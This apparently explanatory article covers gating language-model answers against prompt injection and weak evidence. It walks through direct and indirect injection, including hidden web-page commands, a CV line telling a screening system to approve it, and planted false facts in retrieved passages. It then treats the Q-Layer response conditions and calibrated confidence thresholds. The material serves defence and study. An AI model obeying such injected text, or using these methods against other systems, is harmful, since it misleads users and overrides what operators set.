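# Deciding when a language model may answer: confidence thresholds, evidence checks and gates against prompt injection

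## What does it mean to authorise a response, and what is prompt injection?

A response gate is software outside a language model that decides whether the model's answer may go out. It can release the answer, ask for more information first, or withhold the answer. There are two reasons to want a gate. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, write fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they write. They are also open to prompt injection, in which someone gets text into the model's input that changes what it does, against the wishes of whoever runs it. The term dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). OWASP, a body that publishes security guidance for software, ranks prompt injection as the leading attack on applications built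 on language models.

Suppose a customer types, "How many days do I have to return this?" into the assistant on a shop's website. The answer, 30 days, is in the shop's manual. A search program, called the retriever, looks through the manual and perhaps some web pages for relevant passages. The application puts those passages into a prompt with the shop's own rules and the customer's question, and the model generates a draft. The gate then examines the draft, the passages or both before the customer sees anything. Generating an answer from retrieved passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software company Red Hat describes the last steps as "produce → evaluate → gate → release". It also recommends checking the input text, and checking again when the model tries to use a tool, such as a payment system.

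### One stream of text

By the time the prompt reaches the model, the shop's rules, the customer's question and the web pages are a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. Developers add tags that label each stretch as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Developers intend these labels to carry privilege. The system's rules should override the user's messages, and the model should treat whatever a tool returns as information, never as instructions. But the tags are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model has to learn in training what they mean. Ye and colleagues found that models do not reliably track the labels and rely largely on how a passage sounds.

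A website that looks up customers in a database sends the database a command in SQL, a query language. For nearly 30 years, attackers have typed fragments of SQL into form fields, hoping the database would run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so the database engine never interprets the entry as a command. David C warns security engineers not to expect a similar fix for language models. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no separate slots for commands and data.

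*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but denies that they create a hard security boundary. A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in any model that maps instructions and data into the same vector space without enforced separation between them. It likens such a model to a computer that keeps code and data in shared memory and cannot tell the two apart without external enforcement. The theorem, if it holds, therefore concerns the model on its own. It does not establish what a layer around the model can guarantee, and it gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed.

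### Two kinds of injection, and a page with no command in it

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies prompt injection by the source of the malicious text. In direct injection, the user is the adversary and types the text. In indirect injection, the text is in an outside source, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while handling a user's request, and that user may well be the victim.

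In the shop example, direct injection is a customer typing a command to say 90 days, perhaps to show the reply to a cashier later. In indirect injection, a web page contains the command in text that no human visitor would see. The retriever fetches the page for an honest customer, who then gets the wrong number. David C gives a similar case from recruitment, in which a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview.

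Pages like this exist outside laboratories. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses by Khodayari and colleagues, who confirmed about 15,300 hidden instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one address in 100,000. Roughly 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. The low rate offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can target a particular assistant by putting the text where that assistant will read it.

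Now suppose a different web page states, "Customers have 90 days to return goods." This is false of this shop, but the page contains no instruction and doesn't claim to overrule the manual, so a filter that removed every command would leave it unchanged. The assistant may repeat the 90-day figure because its job is to answer from retrieved passages, which is also why it would repeat the manual's 30-day figure. A false statement placed in the evidence without any instruction is a planted fact. The page's wording would be the same if its author had made an honest mistake or had written about another shop.

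Rai tested whether a detector trained to find injected commands also catches fabricated answers. The detector is a small language model of about half a billion parameters that sits between the retriever and the generator and flags passages whose instructions do not fit the user's question. It missed 2 of 311 test passages that carried such instructions. Rai then ran it on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public collection of fabricated answers engineered so that a RAG system would retrieve and repeat them, and it flagged only 2. Before its training the same model had flagged 14.3% of the fabrications, so training it to find commands seems to have made it less likely to flag text that is suspicious in other ways. The low miss rate on commands is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 311 passages came from the same generator as the training data and Rai did not test attackers who adapt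 to the detector. Rai treats the failure on fabrications as a limit of scope, which seems right, because a sentence like the one about 90 days contains no command to detect.

### Answer, ask or abstain

A gate that can only release or block a response would handle the shop's question badly. If the manual gave one return period for ordinary goods and another for sale items, "this" would be ambiguous, and the sensible reply would be to ask which item the customer bought. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) sorts cases by what information is missing. The system should answer when nothing is missing and the evidence supports a complete line of reasoning. It should ask when the user could supply the missing information. It should abstain, or withhold an answer because the conditions for giving one are not met, when no clarification would supply that information, as with a manual that never mentions returns.

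Baidya's opening example shows why a gate has to check more than the accuracy of the text. Someone asks a legal assistant whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system finds the correct clause and replies that yes, employees qualify after two years of continuous service. The user has worked there for fourteen months. The document was right and the reply was faithful to it, but the system had not established how long the user had worked there, which determined whether they qualified.

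Treating "ask" and "abstain" as the same outcome loses information that the system needs for its next step. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes medical cases in which one more item of evidence would settle the diagnosis from those in which a clinician has to take over. Its procedure lets the model request one more item, and then the model must decide or hand the case on. For the shop, handing on would mean passing the customer to a member of staff.

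Conflicting evidence fits the scheme less neatly. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) gives a separate label to questions for which the retrieved documents support more than one answer, and tries to predict that label before the model writes anything. For example, the shop's manual might give 30 while a web page gives 90. Asking the customer wouldn't help, because the customer doesn't know which is right. The gate might release the 30 if the shop has ranked its manual above the web, or it might abstain and call a human.

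### Three senses of "authorised"

It is natural to say that a gate releases only authorised responses, but the word covers three separate things.

In its oldest computing sense, "authorise" concerns access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines "authorize" as granting a principal (a user, or a program acting for one) access to certain information. For example, any customer may see the returns policy, but not another customer's address, even if the address is correct and the records clearly support it.

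"Authorised" can also mean that the evidence supports the answer. The redundancy reply is not authorised in this sense, and neither is a reply of 90 days that rests on a planted fact. Nobody has seen private information or given an improper order in either case, but the answer lacks adequate support.

Finally, "authorised" can describe the instruction behind the response, meaning that it came from someone entitled to give it. Authority in this sense is a source's right to set rules, and it has little to do with how well informed the source is. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, compares it to a chain of command, in which people follow an order because of where it comes from, so a stray note phrased as an order has no authority. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) applies a similar rule to assistants, under which third-party material can supply information and even guidance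 on how to do the task but cannot authorise a departure from it. This rule excludes the web page's hidden command but not the planted fact, because the page that states 90 only supplies information, which the rule permits.

An instruction can also have authority when the manual doesn't support the answer it requires. For example, the shop's manager is entitled to set the assistant's rules and could order it to answer 90 while the manual still gives 30.

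### Why a rule in the prompt is not a guard

The obvious defence is to write the rule down: "Give only the return period stated in the manual." Computer security has an old standard for judging whether such a rule protects anything. The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different clearances could safely share one computer, and Anderson (1972) reported the panel's answer in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate login. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach other programs, data or devices against a list of what the user may do.

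Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, so that people can know it works. The panel applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended the check while carrying out requests on the program's behalf. The panel judged the operating system too large to verify as the monitor itself, since it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps the three requirements, almost word for word, in its catalogue of security controls, which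 CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces.

Shkolnikov argues that a sentence in the prompt meets none of them. It is open to tampering because later text in the same stream can override it. No step in the program invokes it, and the model may fail to attend to it on a given occasion. The sentence is short enough to check, but the model that has to enforce it is too large, with 26 billion parameters in Shkolnikov's experiments. Telling the model to review its own compliance adds another instruction with the same weaknesses.

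A gate outside the model can do better, but being outside is not enough. Some gates are themselves language models, such as the "critic" model Red Hat describes, which reviews the first model's drafts. The application can ensure that the critic always runs, but nobody can verify such a critic completely, and if it processes the same web page as the first model, the page may influence it too. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the number in the draft with the number in the manual would come much closer to Anderson's standard, but would cover only questions that someone foresaw.

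### Whether injection can be prevented

In a post on the NCSC's website, David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries deal with SQL injection, because a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The post instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the post describes a language model as "inherently confusable" and concludes that the realistic aim is to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

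Filters that look for known bad phrases are weak because attackers can rephrase, and buyers should be wary of any product that claims to "stop" injection. Designers should rely more on safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do. If a shop's assistant only answers questions about returns, the worst outcome of an attack is a wrong answer. If it can also issue refunds, the shop has to plan as if the attacker could issue them directly.

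### Counting successes and costs

To know whether a gate reduces risk, engineers have to count how many attacks succeed with and without it. Suppose the shop's engineers stage 50 attacks, each designed to make the assistant say 90. The assistant says it 20 times without the gate and 3 times with it. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their aim, falls from 40% to 6%.

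They also put 100 ordinary questions to the assistant with no attack present. Alone, it answers 90 of them properly. The gate withholds 9 of those answers, so 81 reach the customer. Clean utility, the share of tasks completed when nobody is attacking, therefore drops from 90% to 81%. Withholding a legitimate response is a false refusal, so the false refusal rate is 9 in 90, or 10%. A gate that withheld everything would reduce both the attack success rate and clean utility to zero, so the attack success rate means little without the other two figures. Shkolnikov adds that a system that ignored all its documents and guessed from what it learnt in training could outscore an honest one on a test of resistance to injection.

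Studies also define success differently. *On Task, Off Track* distinguishes attempted tool calls from completed actions, and judges task completion against the user's original request, not the injected one. Rai reports an attack success rate of 0.6%, but counts every attack the detector misses as a success. The model might have ignored some of those commands anyway, so the rate is not directly comparable to a count of wrong answers. Results also depend on which attacks are tested. If all 50 of the shop's staged attacks contain commands, the 6% covers only hidden and typed instructions, and does not measure how the system handles the page that just states 90.

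## What conditions has a response been asked to meet?

A filter that looks for commands misses the web page that simply states 90 days. An alternative is to specify what an answer must have before it may go out, instead of looking for attacks. Gautier Dorval took this approach in his 2026 Q-Layer proposal. In *About Gautier Dorval*, he describes a career in search engine optimisation, which involves arranging websites so that search engines, and now AI systems, read them as their owners intend. The Q-Layer is part of a body of definitions, rules and commentary that he publishes across several websites. It is one practitioner's doctrine, with no experiments to support it, and is useful because it states the problem clearly.

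*Governance of response conditions (Q-Layer)* (2026) starts from the principle that "a response is not a default state". A chatbot normally answers whatever anyone asks, but under the Q-Layer it must first establish that it is entitled to answer. Dorval extends the principle to attacks in *Q-Layer against injection attacks* (2026), arguing that an injection succeeds when a system responds although it should not, or responds with more certainty than its evidence warrants. The assistant that tells a customer "90 days" has made one of these mistakes, whether the figure came from a typed command, a hidden command or a false sentence.

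### Instruction, context and authority

Discussions of injection usually divide the model's input into instructions and data, but Dorval divides it into instruction, context and authority. Instruction is text that gives commands, such as the shop's rules for its assistant. Context is text that gives information, which covers everything the retriever fetches. Authority is whatever the system may cite or treat as settled truth, which in the shop would be the manual. Authority in this sense doesn't include the power to give orders, so the assistant can rely on the manual for the return period without having to follow commands in it.

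The extra category helps the assistant handle the planted fact. If the manual and the web page are both classed only as data, a rule against obeying data doesn't determine whether the assistant should answer 30 or 90. In Dorval's scheme both texts are context, but only the manual is an authority, so the assistant may read the web page without basing an answer on it.

Dorval is less consistent about whether a planted fact counts as an injection. In *Prompt injection* (2026), he counts misleading content as an injection only if the system treats it as an authority. In *Indirect injection* (2026), he counts it only if it influences the hierarchy of instructions. An assistant that believes the 90-day page has treated it as an authority, but its instructions still rank as they did before, so the page is an injection under the first test but not the second. This inconsistency would be a serious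 problem for a detector, which needs a definition of what to detect. It matters less for the Q-Layer, because its conditions apply to the answer regardless of what went wrong earlier.

### Five conditions against three attacks

Dorval's "minimum grid" for facing injection has five entries:

- **Admissibility:** the request falls within the permitted scope and outside any exclusions.
- **Source:** the answer rests on an admissible authority.
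- **Traceability:** someone can attribute the claim to its origin, and the system has not reconstructed it by analogy.
- **Strength:** the answer is no more certain than its evidence allows.
- **Abstention:** if the conditions fail, the correct outcome is no answer.

Abstention is a fallback, which the system uses when one of the other four conditions fails. Dorval's definitions are specific enough to apply to the shop, though he does not work through a case like it. Suppose the shop limits its assistant to questions about its sales policies and names the manual as the only authority on them.

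| Attack | Admissibility | Source | Traceability | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer types a command to say 90 | Rejects the command, but lets the question about returns through | Blocks 90, which no authority supports | Shows that 90 came from the customer | Blocks 90, since a command is not evidence |
| A web page hides a command to say 90 | Lets the honest customer's question through | Blocks 90, because the page is not an authority | Shows that 90 came from the page | Blocks 90, since a command is not evidence |
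| A web page states 90 as a fact | Lets the honest customer's question through | Blocks 90, because the page is not an authority | Shows that 90 came from the page | Allows at most "another website says 90 days" |

Source provides most of the protection. Admissibility helps only when the customer is the attacker, because in the other two cases the customer has asked an ordinary question. Traceability doesn't block anything in the table, but the Source check needs it to identify which text the 90 came from. In all three cases the fallback is to withhold the 90. The assistant can still answer 30 if it can draft a reply from the manual.

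The grid has two gaps. If someone changed the figure in the manual to 90 days, the false figure would satisfy every condition. The conditions also cover only what an answer says, not what it leaves out. Suppose the manual gives 30 days for ordinary goods and 14 for sale items, and a hidden command tells the assistant not to mention sale items. The answer "You have 30 days" would have a clear origin and good evidence in the manual, but it would be wrong for a customer with a sale item.

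### Other versions of the list

Dorval's doctrine page also lists five conditions, but they are sufficient context, disambiguation, respect for the ranking of sources, the absence of unresolved conflict, and a ban on inventing missing data. This list would handle the sale item better, because a gate that applied disambiguation, which the injection grid lacks, would ask the customer which kind of goods they bought. However, the doctrine page has no equivalent of Strength, so it does not separate a confident answer from a hedged one.

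Interpretive Governance's *Response legitimacy* (2026), on a website that Dorval runs, gives another list of conditions: scope, evidence, provenance, authority and "output fit", which means that the requested form of the answer must stay within declared limits. The lists plainly serve the same purpose, but an engineer would still have to merge them or choose one, and that decision would change which answers the gate releases.

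The possible outcomes also vary. The doctrine page has three: an authorised response, a required clarification and a legitimate non-response. These match Baidya's answer, ask and abstain. *Enforceable response conditions for AI agents* (2026) has five: respond, refuse, stay silent, redirect, or escalate to a human. *Q-Layer* (2026), the longest version of the framework, calls for at least six, including a "qualified" answer and "mandatory silence".

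Dorval's more useful advice is that a refusal should indicate which condition failed, what information is missing and, where possible, which reference to consult. The shop's assistant might reply, "The manual gives no return period for gift cards, so please ask a member of staff." Dorval rejects stock phrases such as "for your safety" unless they point to a rule that someone can check. Naming the failed condition would also help the shop's engineers see whether an attack or a gap in the manual had caused a refusal.

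### The eight rules

The numbered rules come from Interpretive Governance's *Q-Layer governance of response conditions* (2026). In plainer words, they require a system to:

- **QL-1:** identify which authority governs the question.
- **QL-2:** state the conditions for answering instead of assuming them.
- **QL-3:** bring conflicts between authorities into the open, then settle them by a rule or leave them unresolved.
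- **QL-4:** avoid turning descriptive or background material into a binding conclusion.
- **QL-5:** accept abstention as a valid output when the conditions fail.
- **QL-6:** keep each answer, clarification or refusal explainable.
- **QL-7:** keep an authorised answer within the declared scope.
- **QL-8:** support later audit, correction and monitoring.

QL-1 would make the manual govern the question about returns. QL-4 comes closest to addressing the planted fact, since it would stop the assistant from turning a sentence on somebody else's website into a promise by the shop. If two sources both have authority, for example if the shop's manual gives 30 and its own returns page gives 28, QL-3 forbids the assistant from quietly picking one, but the shop must still write the rule that settles the conflict. Throughout the list, the rules describe properties of a well-behaved system but leave the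 shop to work out how to produce them, and none mentions an attacker.

### What Dorval claims and disclaims

On the injection page, Dorval defines the Q-Layer as a layer that "prevents an unauthorized instruction or datum from producing an output considered legitimate". He adds on the same page that the layer is neither a promise of absolute security nor a universal method of detection, though the definition can read like a security claim. The doctrine page goes further and calls the principle "neither a moral posture nor a security mechanism".

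Dorval resolves such clashes in *Ontological architecture* by ranking his pages, with doctrine above clarifications. The injection page is a clarification, so the denial should prevail. The word "legitimate" also makes the claim weaker than it sounds. An answer that breaks the conditions is illegitimate by definition, so the claim could be true even if the customer reads "90 days" on the screen. To protect the customer, something has to stop the text from reaching them.

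The doctrine page explicitly does not assume that a model will comply with its rules. A system might read them on the web, or encounter them through an index built by another program, in a prompt where someone has pasted them, or in later training. A pasted rule is open to Shkolnikov's objection that later text can override it. Dorval insists in *Response conditions* (2026) that the conditions are an output rule and not a prompt, but an output rule needs a component to enforce it, and the doctrine page doesn't identify one.

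InferensLab's *Governance surfaces, stop-rules, and precedence*, from another of his projects, also separates permission to answer from permission to act. For example, a gate that allows the assistant to state the return period does not also allow it to issue a refund.

### No public implementation, and no test against attacks

The Q-Layer appears to have no public implementation as a working gate and no published test against prompt injection. Dorval links to a code repository, but *Clarification* (2026) describes it as a simulation made of conceptual flows and examples, with no executable code and no guarantee of security or performance. He deliberately leaves scoring formulas, thresholds, test catalogues, datasets and implementation guides off his website, Interpretive Governance, and calibrated scoring is available only to clients. A private version may therefore exist, but outsiders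 cannot judge whether it works.

Some websites publish conditions that AI answers should meet. Better Robots.txt's *Response legitimacy* lists some for answers about that software product. One is that an AI system should withhold an answer when it doesn't know which version the question concerns. These conditions are requests to any AI system that reads the site, and they take effect only if the system's developer or the model itself acts on them. Dorval acknowledges the same limit in *Answer legitimacy* (2026), noting that his published rules do not prove that any agent applied them while running.

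*Q-Metrics* (2026) describes the indicators he publishes, which are drawn from records of visits to his governance files. They include the proportion of expected files that visitors consulted and the proportion of visits that strayed from those files. A high score would suggest that systems can find the rules, but the shop could not learn from it how often an injected command changes an answer.

Dorval has, however, set out the requirements for a proper test in *Formalized test cases and interpretive fixtures*: a fixed set of documents, an explicit question, locked versions, an expected range of outputs and a clear condition for failure. One of his examples, an official page and a secondary page that contradict each other, is very close to the shop's case. An engineer could build the test in an afternoon from the manual, the 90-day page and the customer's question, counting any reply of 90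 as a failure. Dorval's page gives no results from a test of this kind, and he warns that success on one local case may not generalise.

### What an engineer would have to add

*Source hierarchy* (2026) recommends labelling sources as canonical, supporting, derivative, contextual, historical, contradictory or excluded, then using the labels to rank which source governs a claim. It does not settle who should assign the labels. On his own site, Dorval puts his machine-readable governance files first and treats everything outside his listed sources as secondary. A shop can rank its own manual in the same way. But an assistant that compares return policies across the web cannot accept each site's ranking of itself, because the site with the false 90-day return period can also call itself canonical. The operator would have to keep the ranking somewhere that retrieved pages cannot alter, and would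 need a reliable record of where each passage came from.

The required strength of evidence has to be defined by a number, or at least by a test with a definite result. *Q-Layer* requires an "evidence threshold" for each kind of answer but leaves the adopter to set it. Dorval rules out equating legitimacy with a confidence score, so a high probability from the model could not be enough by itself. The engineer might combine such a score with a separate check that the manual supports the draft, but the doctrine includes no way to weigh one against the other. Checking the number in the draft against the manual would be enough for the shop's question, but that kind of check would not have caught the redundancy reply, which lacked a fact about the user.

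The designer also has to decide what runs the check and when. Dorval wants systems to classify the conditions before generation, and says they must test legitimacy again after the model has combined its sources into an answer. Before generation, a program can check whether the question is in scope and whether an admissible source exists, but it can't compare a draft's certainty with the evidence until there is a draft. Ordinary code could make the early checks if the shop's categories are simple. Judging whether a free-form answer overstates its evidence would probably take a person or another language model.

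If the checker is a language model, the web page's hidden command may sway it too, so the defence depends partly on what the checker reads. The engineer could have ordinary code discard every passage from outside the manual and show the checker only the question, the manual's clause and the draft. The checker would then not see the web page itself, but it might still see the command, because the first model wrote the draft after reading the page and may have copied the command into it. In direct injection, the customer's question also contains the command. Code that extracts only the number from the draft would avoid both routes, but it would work only for questions whose answer is a number.

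## How is a confidence threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Dorval leaves the choice of a numerical threshold to the engineer. The obvious score to compare with it is the model's confidence, which is meant to track the probability that an answer is correct. The gate then needs only a confidence score for each draft and a line of code to make the comparison.

### Where the number comes from

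The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model its own earlier answer and had it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence is available from any model, including those offered only through an online interface.

A model also computes a probability for every token it might write next. For a multiple-choice question, an engineer can read off the probability of the chosen option. For a longer answer, multiplying the token probabilities penalises length, so Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used their geometric mean in *I-CALM*. They could do this for only one of their three models because the interfaces to the other two did not supply token probabilities.

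Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how many answers agree. Suppose the shop's assistant answers the returns question ten times. Seven replies give 30 days in various wordings, two give 14 and one gives 28. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), the model itself judges which replies match. Each 30-day reply matches six others, so the 30-day answer scores 6.

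The engineer can also sort the replies into clusters by meaning and measure how spread out the replies are across the clusters. Farquhar and colleagues published this measure, called semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024. If three clusters hold shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the replies, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be zero if all ten replies meant the same thing. A program that counted ten different wordings as ten different answers would get 2.30, making the assistant look far less certain than it is.

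Agreement shows only that the model is consistent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect when a model is completely sure of a wrong answer. If the assistant reads the web page with the false 90-day period and repeats that figure each time, all ten replies will agree on a wrong answer.

### Calibration, coverage and error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Raw token probabilities can be poorly calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues corrected them by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They used 1,000 separate questions to find the constant that minimised the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For GPT-4o it was 4.1. A constant above 1 makes probabilities less extreme, so the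 model's raw confidence had been much too high. After scaling, the gap averaged 4.6 percentage points.

To be useful to a gate, a confidence score has to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.637, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would have released either all of the answers or none.

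Two figures describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of requests that the gate lets the system answer, and selective error is the share of released answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower selective error too. Zong and colleagues measured both for GPT-5 mini on a set of questions about obscure facts:

| Method | Coverage | Selective error | Right answers kept | Wrong answers caught |
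|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% | 87.7% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% | 66.0% |

To fill the last two columns, they made the model guess whenever it had abstained, then checked the guess. The "I don't know" instruction gave the lowest selective error, but it also made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right, which selective error doesn't measure.

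### Deriving the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models ignore this difference, giving one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know". A guess can then raise the score but never lower it, so a model that maximises its score never abstains.

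They propose to state a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when the confidence q exceeds the target t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula) and 9 points at 0.9.

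An engineer can also calculate the threshold from the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold is c/(1 + c). For example, a shop that thinks a wrong return period does four times as much harm as a right one does good should set its threshold at 0.8. Choosing c is harder. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users, and they regard the particular confidence targets in a test as somewhat arbitrary.

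Abstaining can have value of its own, for instance when the customer then asks a member of staff who knows the answer. If abstaining has a payoff of a, the threshold rises to (c + a)/(c + 1). Zong and colleagues told their models in the prompt that a correct answer scored 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0.4, which puts the threshold at 0.7. A model that had accurate confidence and maximised its expected payoff would be right at least 70% of the time when it answered. GPT-5 mini was right in about 64.5% of the cases it answered. Zong and colleagues don't claim that models maximise expected payoffs, so this is not surprising, but it means that announcing a penalty for errors does not guarantee a particular error rate.

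Training a model to follow a stated target has also been difficult. Wu and colleagues trained one with Kalai's penalties, varying the target from question to question, but the model did not adjust to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same question and divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of the scores. When the attempts earn only two different scores, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size, so an error at a target of 0.9 has no more effect than an error at 0.5. He, He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets, where the penalty would otherwise grow without limit.

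Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased their four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. A user who asks for 90% accuracy therefore gets about 81%. He and colleagues describe the theoretical result as idealised, because a model's uncertainty may not match its true chance of being correct.

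### What a test of 300 answers establishes

A gate outside the model can enforce its threshold exactly, but the engineers still need to know the error rate at that threshold. They can measure this rate on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used to build the system. Suppose the shop's gate releases 300 answers at a threshold of 0.8 and 6 of them are wrong, so the observed selective error is 2%. This is consistent with the threshold, because 0.8 is the lowest confidence the gate accepts and most released answers may have much higher confidence.

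Another 300 questions might by chance have produced ten errors instead of six, so the true error rate could be higher than 2%. The Clopper–Pearson method sets an upper limit at the highest true rate that would still produce six or fewer errors in 300 at least 5% of the time. That rate is about 3.9%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The method gives a limit at or above the true rate in at least 95% of such tests. This 95% is unrelated to the model's confidence.

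Even if none of the 300 answers were wrong, the true error rate could be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of roughly 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Three hundred correct answers therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the engineers would need about 3,000 correct answers with no errors.

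These bounds hold for a threshold that the engineers fixed before looking at the results, but they will usually want to try several and keep the one that answers the most questions. *COIN* (2025), a method for selective question answering, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound at each candidate threshold and selects the most permissive one whose bound stays within the target. However, each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and with ten thresholds the chance that at least one is too low can approach 50%. Selecting the most permissive threshold favors those whose bounds are too low.

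The simplest repair, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the ten thresholds, so that each bound has to hold with 99.5% confidence. Applied to the same 6 errors in 300, the choice of method changes the limit considerably:

| Method | Upper limit on selective error |
|---|---|
| Observed rate with no margin | 2.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson, one threshold fixed in advance | 3.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson, corrected for ten thresholds | 5.1% |
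| Hoeffding, one threshold fixed in advance | 9.1% |

If the shop's target is 5%, the gate passes on the first two rows and fails on the others. Hoeffding's formula is valid, but it is loose when errors are rare because the margin it adds depends only on the sample size. Engineers can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of questions and computing the bound on a fresh set.

A strict target may also leave no threshold that qualifies. A method that often has this result may be useless to a shop, even if it is safe in theory. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) compares the uncorrected, Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson approaches and reports how often no threshold qualifies, along with selective error and the share of answers accepted.

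### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods choose the threshold and supply a guarantee in one procedure, without assuming anything about how the model works inside. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply one to abstention:

1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers, and choose the highest acceptable risk, α.
2. For each question, sample several answers. Take the answer that matches the most others as the candidate, and use its number of matches as the score.
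3. For each possible threshold, count the questions on which the gate would release a wrong answer. Call this number W. Abstentions and correct answers both count as zero.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (W + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α.
5. When a new question arrives, release the candidate if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstain.

With 499 calibration questions and an α of 2%, the gate may release at most 9 wrong answers in calibration, since (9 + 1)/500 is 2%. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new question as if the gate will release a wrong answer to it. The probability of releasing a wrong answer, averaged over calibration sets and new questions, is then at most α.

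The proof requires the calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, so nothing about the new question should show that it came last. Customers' questions from last month and next month may meet this requirement, but probably won't if the shop starts selling to another country in between.

The guarantee limits only the joint probability that the gate answers and is wrong. A gate that answers one question in ten and gets a fifth of those answers wrong meets the 2% limit, although a customer who receives an answer faces a 20% chance of error. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the basic argument guarantees little for a single set. With an α of 2%, it rules out only a true risk of 40% or more, at 95% confidence. They also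 derive tighter versions that require more data or a more cautious threshold.

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) target the probability that a released answer is correct, which is the figure the customer cares about. They fix the share of questions the system will answer (its coverage), then use Bayes' rule. If a model is right on 60% of all questions, and the gate answers 70% of them while keeping 90% of the correct answers, then 0.9 × 0.6/0.7, or about 77%, of the released answers are correct. A better confidence score raises this percentage by keeping more of the correct answers at the same coverage. The derivation treats the accuracy observed in calibration as the true accuracy, so any sampling error in that figure carries over to the bound. Measured correctness among released answers averaged 75% over six datasets, so one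 answer in four was still wrong.

### When an attacker chooses the input

The Clopper–Pearson bound and the conformal guarantee both apply to questions drawn in the same way as the calibration questions, but an attacker chooses questions differently. Someone who finds a question that the shop's assistant answers wrongly with high confidence can ask it repeatedly and get a wrong answer every time, while the 3.9% bound may still hold for ordinary customers. Testing another 3,000 ordinary questions would tighten the bound for those customers but would not reduce the attacker's success.

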